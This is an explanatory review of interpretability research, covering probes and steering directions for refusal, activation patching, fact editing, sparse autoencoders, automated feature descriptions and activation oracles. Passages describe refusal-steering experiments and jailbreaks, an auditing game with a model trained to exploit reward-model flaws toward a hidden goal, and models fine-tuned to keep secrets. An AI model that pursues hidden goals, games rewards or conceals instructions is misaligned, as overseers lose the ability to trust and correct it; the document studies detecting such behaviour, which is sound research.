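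This problem is more awkward with real prompts, because harmful requests are the ones that models refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, encodes harm and refusal separately. Harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along a harm direction, but that direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). A probe trained to separate refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could therefore score almost perfectly by detecting harm instead of refusal.

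### Control tasks

A probe may also do well because, with enough weights, a classifier can memorise almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which *Excess Separability* (2026) takes up. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which each word got a random label and kept it wherever it appeared, so the probe could do well only by memorising words. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". If a probe gets 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, we have little reason to think its accuracy comes from the model's representations rather than memorisation. Scores of 95% and 60% would be much better evidence that it does.

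For refusal, a researcher could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new prompts about the same topics. (Giving every prompt its own random label would be no use, since nothing could predict the labels of new prompts.)

This check catches memorising but not confounding. The probe in the two-number example would pass, because the layer does encode phrasing. *Excess Separability* also summarises Belinkov's conclusion from a survey of probing that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, and that a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats such nonlinear information as a warning that steering by adding a direction is unlikely to work at that layer.

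### Making a model refuse

The usual way to find a steering direction needs no classifier. Researchers average the activations over prompts that a model should decline, average them again over harmless prompts, and subtract:

$$r=\frac{\bar h_{\text{decline}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{decline}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert},\qquad h'=h+\alpha r.$$

The division gives $r$ a length of one. While the model generates its reply, researchers replace $h$ with $h'$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of $r$ is added. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding such a direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

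In the two-number example, $r$ points equally along harm and phrasing. A push of length 1 along $r$ raises the harm number by 0.71, while the same push along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.24. So $r$ gives about three times as much control, though it is a slightly worse detector than the probe, getting 96% of the prompts right. The probe relies mainly on the cleanest signal, whether or not the model uses it.

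Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated eleven directions from different sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others contained requests that a chat model cannot fulfil, or that left out information it would need. The researchers added each direction at increasing strengths and tested the model on harmful and harmless requests. With every direction, refusal rates for both types of request rose together towards saturation.

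A result like this needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B seemed to reverse 23% of the model's judgements about requests. In a rerun with random directions for comparison, the harm direction reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe". In Qwen2.5-14B it reversed 33%, and the paper bases its causal claim on that model alone.

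If the comparison comes out well, then by Joshi and colleagues' standard we can say that changing the activations here changes refusal under the conditions tested. This causal claim is useful, but it does not show that the model's own refusals come about this way, or that the same change will work on new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

### "The model has a refusal variable"

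Joshi and colleagues sort the questions about refusal by the rungs of Pearl's causal ladder.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do these activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
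| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, would a certain change have made the model refuse? | It would have done so on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The claim that a model has a refusal variable is stronger than any row of the table supports. It means that something inside the model normally carries the decision to refuse, and that the steering direction picks it out. But the direction may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle". Before calling it a variable, they would want to see that it works on new kinds of prompt, that its effects are specific, and that changes to it combine with the model's other computations as they should.

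They also checked how often published claims go beyond the evidence in this way. They marked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models, and about half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. This result depends a lot on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad research.

Joad's eleven directions all raised refusal by similar amounts, even though most pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 and several pairs were close to right angles. If researchers had calculated only one, its success would have made it look like the only refusal direction.

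A single variable could still underlie these results. Suppose each direction is a mixture of one shared refusal direction and a component specific to its own prompts. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 would then each have a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared direction, so adding either one would push the model substantially along it. The nearly orthogonal pairs fit this explanation less well. The steering results are compatible with one variable or with several, which is the problem of identifiability again.

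The choice of direction does affect what the model writes, in ways the refusal rate doesn't measure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared directions derived from questions a model cannot answer with directions derived from requests it should not answer. Both kinds generally raised refusal, most in Llama models and least in Gemma models, but the models gave different reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues likewise found that some directions produced replies citing policy, while others produced replies asking for missing details.

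### Directions that detect well and steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) is the largest direct comparison of detection and steering, but it covers 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, not refusal. The researchers built detectors for each concept in two Gemma models, then steered the models with the same directions. They measured detection by the probability that a detector ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

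| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The first three methods were statistically indistinguishable as detectors, but the best of them at steering scored more than five times as high as the worst. The word counter detected concepts nearly as well without using the activations, so a detection score above 0.9 was easy to reach on these passages.

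*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports the explanation suggested by the two-number example. It restricted probes to directions where changes strongly affect later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the probes steered much better, often about as well as the difference in means. Ordinary probes evidently relied on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the model.

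A related kind of refusal is declining to answer a question about something that does not exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe perfectly separated invented places and people from real ones, but the model still made up answers to most questions about the invented ones. The difference in means between the two groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse even less often.

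They then built directions by hand from the words a model tends to begin its answers with. One that made cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" more likely cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. In a harder test, they turned that direction by 15 degrees towards one for openings such as "No" and "cannot". The model then declined to answer 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding inventions, and wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. This is decent control, but it works by making the first words of a refusal more likely, so it explains little about how the model detects that it lacks the information.

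Galeone and colleagues report that their detection and refusal directions are about 83 degrees apart. This is weak evidence about the cause of the failure, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are close to a right angle. They found similarly low cosines for behaviour they could steer easily, and they warn against using the angle to predict whether steering will succeed.

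Steering can also be unreliable even when it works on average. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the trait at different steering strengths, then fitted a line to the results. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the preference weakened as steering towards the trait increased.

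Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the order. They did not test how well the same vectors detect the traits, so their results show unreliable control but not whether the vectors are better at detection.

Detection and control are related, though. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 similar sets and found that steering was more reliable where a vector separated the positive and negative examples better. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers one explanation for both the link and its failures, proposing that probes and steering directions track the probability the model assigns to each answer rather than the named concept. On this account, a direction seems to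 carry honesty or safety when the probable answers are also the honest or safe ones, but its effect can reverse when the two conflict.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) tested whether changing the activations of four models could make them bring up topics such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco while completing open-ended prompts. Probes identified the topics with 100% accuracy. But when the same probes were used as steering directions, the topic appeared only after large changes to the activations, and strong steering made the text repetitive.

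The most successful methods used the model's own weights for turning activations into words. With them, the model mentioned the topic about half the time before its text became noticeably less coherent. Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods. Prompting also generally did better on harder targets, such as making the model write in French. Bhalla and colleagues call the underlying problem the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas.

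Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap may be larger or smaller in today's leading models. A gap is possible in a model of any size because of how probes are trained.

### Control through an unintended pathway

Even a change that has exactly the intended effect may not act on what the researcher had in mind. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching. In that method, a researcher runs a model on prompt A, saves some activations, and inserts them while the model processes prompt B. A narrower version copies only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length one:

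$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose the model refuses prompt A and answers prompt B. Its activation along one direction is +1 for A and −1 for B, but no later part of the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of direction "disconnected". Along another direction, the activation is 0 for both prompts. Raising it to 1 would cause a refusal, but it never rises on prompts like these. They call this kind "dormant".

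Let $v$ point halfway between the two directions, so that $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The value of $v\cdot h$ is $1/\sqrt2$ for A and $-1/\sqrt2$ for B. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$ to B's activations, which go from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The dormant activation is now 1, so the model refuses. The first component of $v$ has no effect on the output, and neither prompt normally activates the second, so $v$ only appears to carry the decision from one prompt to the other.

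Makelov et al. (2023) found what they took to be real cases of an "interpretability illusion" in GPT-2, including one in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov's test removes the part of the patched direction $v$ that cannot affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. The reply applies this test to a tiny network that copies its input through one obvious hidden unit. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output to 5. After the removal, the output is only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit that does carry the input.

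Another objection in the reply is that the patches in the supposedly misleading GPT-2 layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. These objections weaken both the test and the evidence that such cases are common. But the arithmetic still holds, so a successful patch does not by itself show that the model normally uses the patched direction. The same doubt applies to a steering vector, which may push activations to values they never take during ordinary refusals.

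### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers studying stored facts ran into this problem early. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their method, causal tracing, disrupts the model's processing of the subject's name and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring the activations in one place brings back "Paris", that place matters for recalling the fact. They then changed the weights in the places they found, and the model gave a new answer. This looked like good evidence that the fact was stored there.

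A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the traced location did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits could work in layers where, according to the tracing, the fact was not stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. The edit adds a simple term to a layer's weights $W$, so that for incoming activations $x$ the layer's output becomes

$$(W+uv^{\top})x=Wx+(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

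If $v$ responds to activations about the Eiffel Tower and $u$ pushes the model towards "Rome", the model will answer "Rome" even if $W$ never stored the tower's location. Such edits are approximately equivalent to patches along one direction, so they can also work by opening a dormant pathway. A successful edit shows where someone can insert a different answer, whereas tracing is meant to find the activations that matter when the model recalls a fact.

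Other work has questioned what the edits change. Makelov and colleagues cite findings that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might say the tower is there and still recommend the Paris metro for getting to it. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits can fail when someone rewords the question, and that several edits do not combine well. In their view, editing a fact requires isolating an individual element of the model's representation, whereas steering may need only the right group of dimensions, and classification only a way to separate two classes.

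Researchers still pursue editing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the ways interpretability might make AI safer. But successfully editing a fact is no longer good evidence that the fact was stored in the edited place.

### Control as the test of an interpretation

Some researchers argue that because a probe can be perfectly accurate and still mislead, we should judge interpretations by whether acting on them works. Bhalla and colleagues call intervention a fundamental goal of interpretability and use it to measure whether an explanation is correct. For example, if a feature represents yoga, increasing its activation should make the model write more about yoga. *ObserverBench* (2026) applies a similar standard by testing whether an estimate of a model's mechanism supports a particular intervention.

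This test exposes failures that don't show up in accuracy, as with Galeone's perfect detector, and it fits Woodward's account of explanation. It is also hard to name a better test that researchers can run today, and judging an interpretation by whether it looks plausible is certainly worse.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the prediction is more specific. All eleven of Joad's directions produced more refusals, so that result could not show which of them, if any, the model uses. Prompting did better on Bhalla's test than any interpretation did, and it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

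Wu, Geiger and colleagues use a stricter version. They write down a simple causal model of how the network does a task, match its variables to parts of the network, and swap the values of those parts between inputs. They then count how often the network's output is exactly what the simple model predicts. In one study of a language model on a reasoning task, the predictions were right about 85% of the time, even on unfamiliar inputs. A false account would be unlikely to match that often by chance. They add that even a score of 100% would show only that the account is faithful for the interventions they tried.

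A researcher could test a claim about a refusal variable in the same way, by increasing the proposed variable while the model reads a request for a cake recipe. The model should refuse, but if the variable is separate from the model's judgement of harm, the model should still say that the recipe is harmless when asked. If it calls the recipe dangerous, the researcher has probably changed its judgement of harm, which then led it to refuse.

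## Sparse autoencoders and what they turned out to be good for

A researcher who wants to test for a refusal variable must already suspect that one exists. Probes and steering directions have the same limit, because somebody must first name a concept and collect examples of it. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations without choosing concepts in advance. The training produces thousands of candidate features, and researchers then look at what each one responds to.

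### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its output is one of the numbers that make up the activations. If each neuron stood for one concept, reading a model would be fairly easy. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activations for one token are 2,304 numbers. Text can be about many more things than that, but any one passage is about only a few of them. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, let the directions overlap, and seldom confuse one concept with another. Researchers call this superposition.

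Imagine a layer with only four neurons, whose activations for the word "Einstein" are (4, 1, 3, 1). Suppose these activations are the sum of three concepts.

| Concept | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Germany | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Famous person | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

All three concepts contribute to the first neuron's value of 4. A passage with only Germany, at strength 8, would produce the same value, so nobody could tell from this neuron alone what the text was about.

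### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate, much smaller network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, most of which are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and it has a length of one. Together these directions form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average over a great deal of text:

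$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 16,384 features, with about 80 active at a time.

Suppose the SAE for the four-neuron layer has six features: the three in the table, plus music, France and rain. For "Einstein", its encoder gives the first three features strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and leaves the others at zero. The decoder then rebuilds (4, 1, 3, 1) exactly. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is $0+0.1\times7=0.7$. Leaving out "famous person" would reduce the penalty to 0.6, but the first number would come out as 3 instead of 4. That error would add 1, raising the loss to 1.6.

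A sparse autoencoder produces features without labels. To work out what a feature means, people read the passages that activate it most strongly or ask another language model to write a label.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the model uses the features. If later layers ignored Germany, the Germany feature would still help to rebuild the activations, so the SAE would still learn it. The loss can even be lower with the wrong features. Suppose the dictionary has room for a seventh feature that points along (4, 1, 3, 1). Those activations have a length of $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$, so the new feature could rebuild them on its own at a strength of 5.2, for a loss of only 0.52. The SAE would then show a single "Einstein" feature, even if the model was computing with three separate concepts.

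Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found features like this in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. In their simpler illustration with three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". With the larger dictionary, each object activates one feature instead of two.

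### Different runs, different features

Early work on superposition set the goal of being able to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a complete list, people might be able to check that a model would never lie, for example. Leask and colleagues call the features on such a list canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test for completeness, they moved features one at a time from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something the dictionary already represented. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The "Einstein" result shows that features in larger dictionaries can be compounds.

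SAEs also don't find a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features trained on a much smaller model. Many unshared features still had clear meanings, so any single training run misses some interpretable features.

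SAEs that reconstruct about equally well can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, the smaller training run came very close to the larger one on reconstruction, but only 29% of its features closely matched features from the larger run, and with 5 million tokens the share was 2%.

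The features that disappear between runs seem to matter less than the others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared either almost always or almost never. (The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because the model, dictionary and matching rule were all different.) The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Switching them off did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable features.

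Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space. Two SAEs may divide up the same region in different ways, just as two people can describe every point in a field using different pairs of axes, neither more correct than the other. This is another case of the identifiability problem.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best recent defence of stable features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few features in a fixed "atomic" set, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of the set, starting with the most common features. In their tests, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 features. Some general features that disappeared as the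 SAEs grew came back in still larger ones, as the theory predicts.

This fits the earlier results better than it might seem to, since Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features were the ones all their runs shared. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, not chat models. A feature that appears in every run also may not be one the model uses. If the training text contains a lot about tennis, most SAEs will probably find a tennis feature, whether or not the model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic labels. Those models had learned nothing, so a readable feature is weak evidence about what a model has learned to do.

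### Detecting and steering known concepts

Even without a complete list, SAE features could be useful if they were close enough to a model's own concepts. In 2024, one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team was to scale SAEs to larger models. The next year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported a test of whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

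They chose the task of detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick up fewer of these and so work better on new data. They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some with jailbreaks attached. The new data came from other collections and included different jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

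The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted those examples well and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

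Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant directions, since linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Or the accidental differences may have had their own features, so limiting a probe to a few features would not exclude them.

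The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, which presumably helped the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They included cases where SAEs might have had an advantage, such as those with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, but ordinary probes still did better on average. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough simple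 method to compare them with.

Unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, went no better. Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge that could be misused by suppressing the related SAE features. This worked to some extent, but it damaged the model's other abilities at least as much as an existing method did.

The main evidence on steering is *AxBench*. It took its concepts from existing labels for SAE features, which should have suited the SAEs, but steering with the labelled features scored only 0.165 out of 2, less than the difference in means and far less than prompting. As detectors, the features scored 0.695, well below even the word counter. When *AxBench* used labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

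A year later Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that poor labels explained much of this. They matched features to the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several of the sites, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

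This shows that some SAE features can steer a model well. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that the dictionary represented best, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't assume that the dictionary represents it well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

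### Finding unknown concepts

SAEs have done better when nobody knew in advance what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Chat models learn partly from a reward model, which scores their replies. The researchers taught the chat model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It came to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

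The teams knew neither the goal nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams found the goal, and SAE features were among the tools that helped. The teams also used clever prompts and searched the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much the SAEs added. But it does show that investigators can use features to find leads on something they couldn't have named in advance, which they could not have done with a probe for "exploits the reward model".

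Another discovery came from Javier Ferrando and colleagues, who compared SAE features on the names of real and invented athletes, films, cities and songs. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. In a chat model, raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about well-known people, and raising the "known" one made it invent facts about people who did not exist. Using the SAE to find candidate features and then intervening on them gave much stronger evidence than the labels alone. In Galeone's experiment, by contrast, a difference in means separated real from invented names perfectly but did not make the model refuse.

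*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixed record by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Detection, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that somebody has specified, so a method trained on examples of that concept has an obvious advantage. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, and its reconstruction loses some of the information they contain. In discovery, people don't yet know the concept they are looking for. They need a list of candidates that is long enough to include the right one and short enough to search, and supervised methods don't provide one.

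Their main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked out the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one, for example as "protests or actions of dissent". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

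An unreliable feature does less harm when a researcher is looking for hypotheses. Suppose the protest feature misses a third of the headlines about protests. A detector built on it would miss them too, but the researcher only needs it to get the idea that protests might affect clicks. They can then test that idea without the SAE, by having people or a language model label every headline and checking whether those about protests get more clicks.

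Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest that SAEs could help bridge the gap between prediction and explanation, because they turn unreadable predictors into readable ones. This helps only partly, since a readable predictor may not cause the outcome it predicts. Headlines about protests may get more clicks because they appear on days with dramatic news, just as customers who report bugs renew because they need the product. A website would have to vary the headline on the same story to find out whether mentioning protests affects clicks.

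SAEs may also be unnecessary for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, could reveal the same kinds of flaws in datasets. One SAE also misses many of the features that another would find, so an investigator who sees no sign of a hidden goal can't conclude that the model doesn't have one.

### Unfinished engineering or a wrong idea

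Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but did not call it useless, and they said it was extremely hard to tell which flaws researchers could fix. Some flaws have specific causes. In feature absorption, for example, an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a separate feature for "lion". The general feature stays off for "lion" because training rewards the SAE for using fewer features. Anyone who relied on the general feature to find words starting with L would miss some for no visible reason.

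Matryoshka SAEs reduce this problem by training nested dictionaries. In one version, the first 512 of 16,384 features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and so must progressively larger groups. This favors early features that stay general. Smith and colleagues were encouraged that such a small change had helped so much.

Instability may be partly fixable too. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained about as much of the variation in the activations as an ordinary one, with more reproducible features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg likewise argue for training larger SAEs, provided the level of sparsity is right. These results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as accidents of training. They have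 less bearing on whether a model uses the features, because the new SAEs are still trained to reconstruct activations.

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of a later part of the model from the activations at an earlier one. Its features therefore have to capture something about what the model computes, not just what its activations contain. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field any more than SAEs had. Part of the old problem also remains, because training rewards a correct output and two different sets of features could produce the same one. To find out which set, if either, matches the model's own steps, researchers would still have to change a feature and check whether the model responds as predicted.

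## Descriptions of a model's activations in plain words

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label by hand, so most labels come from language models. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023, for the neurons of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model receives passages with the neuron's activity on them and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activity. Although the description reads like an explanation, its score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activity.

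### A good score for the wrong concept

Suppose a neuron responds to French. In the test text, every French passage happens to be a recipe, and every recipe is in French. The guessing model gives 10 to passages that fit the description and 0 to the rest. (The real method makes a guess for each token, but one number per passage is enough here.)

| Test passage | Neuron's activity | Guess from "recipes" | Guess from "French text" |
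|---|---|---|---|
| Onion soup recipe, in French | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Pancake recipe, in French | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Bean stew recipe, in French | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Football report, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather forecast, in English | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter to a bank, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both descriptions lead to the same guesses, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activity. The descriptions could then be tested on four new passages, a recipe and a weather forecast in each language. If the neuron's activity is 8 for French and 0 for English, "French text" scores 1 and "recipes" scores 0.

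*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Bills and colleagues warned that the score can't distinguish a description of what a neuron does from a description of something that merely correlates with it.

Even a correct description specifies only when the neuron is active. Joshi and colleagues therefore place this evidence on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. To learn what the neuron does, someone would have to change its activity and see, for instance, whether the model starts replying in French.

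### Features of untrained networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether the scores at least differ between a trained network and an untrained one. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. They scored each description with a test that takes less compute, in which a language model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature.

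Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in the larger models, but worse in the smallest models.

A likely reason is that a random network still treats a word in much the same way each time it appears. Every token enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random weights turn that list into activations that an SAE can detect. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is then easy to find and describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random list, the scores fell almost to chance.

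A high average score is therefore weak evidence of learning. The descriptions themselves may still be correct, since "responds to the word Tuesday" can be true of a feature in a random network. Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features should. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a random network.

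### Activation oracles

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind on a wider range of questions than earlier researchers had used. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

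$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions a chat model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or give the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The oracle learned to predict these answers, none of which described how the model under study computes anything.

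Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Given activations and a single question, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them. On that model, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. On three of the paper's four main tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only use prompts.

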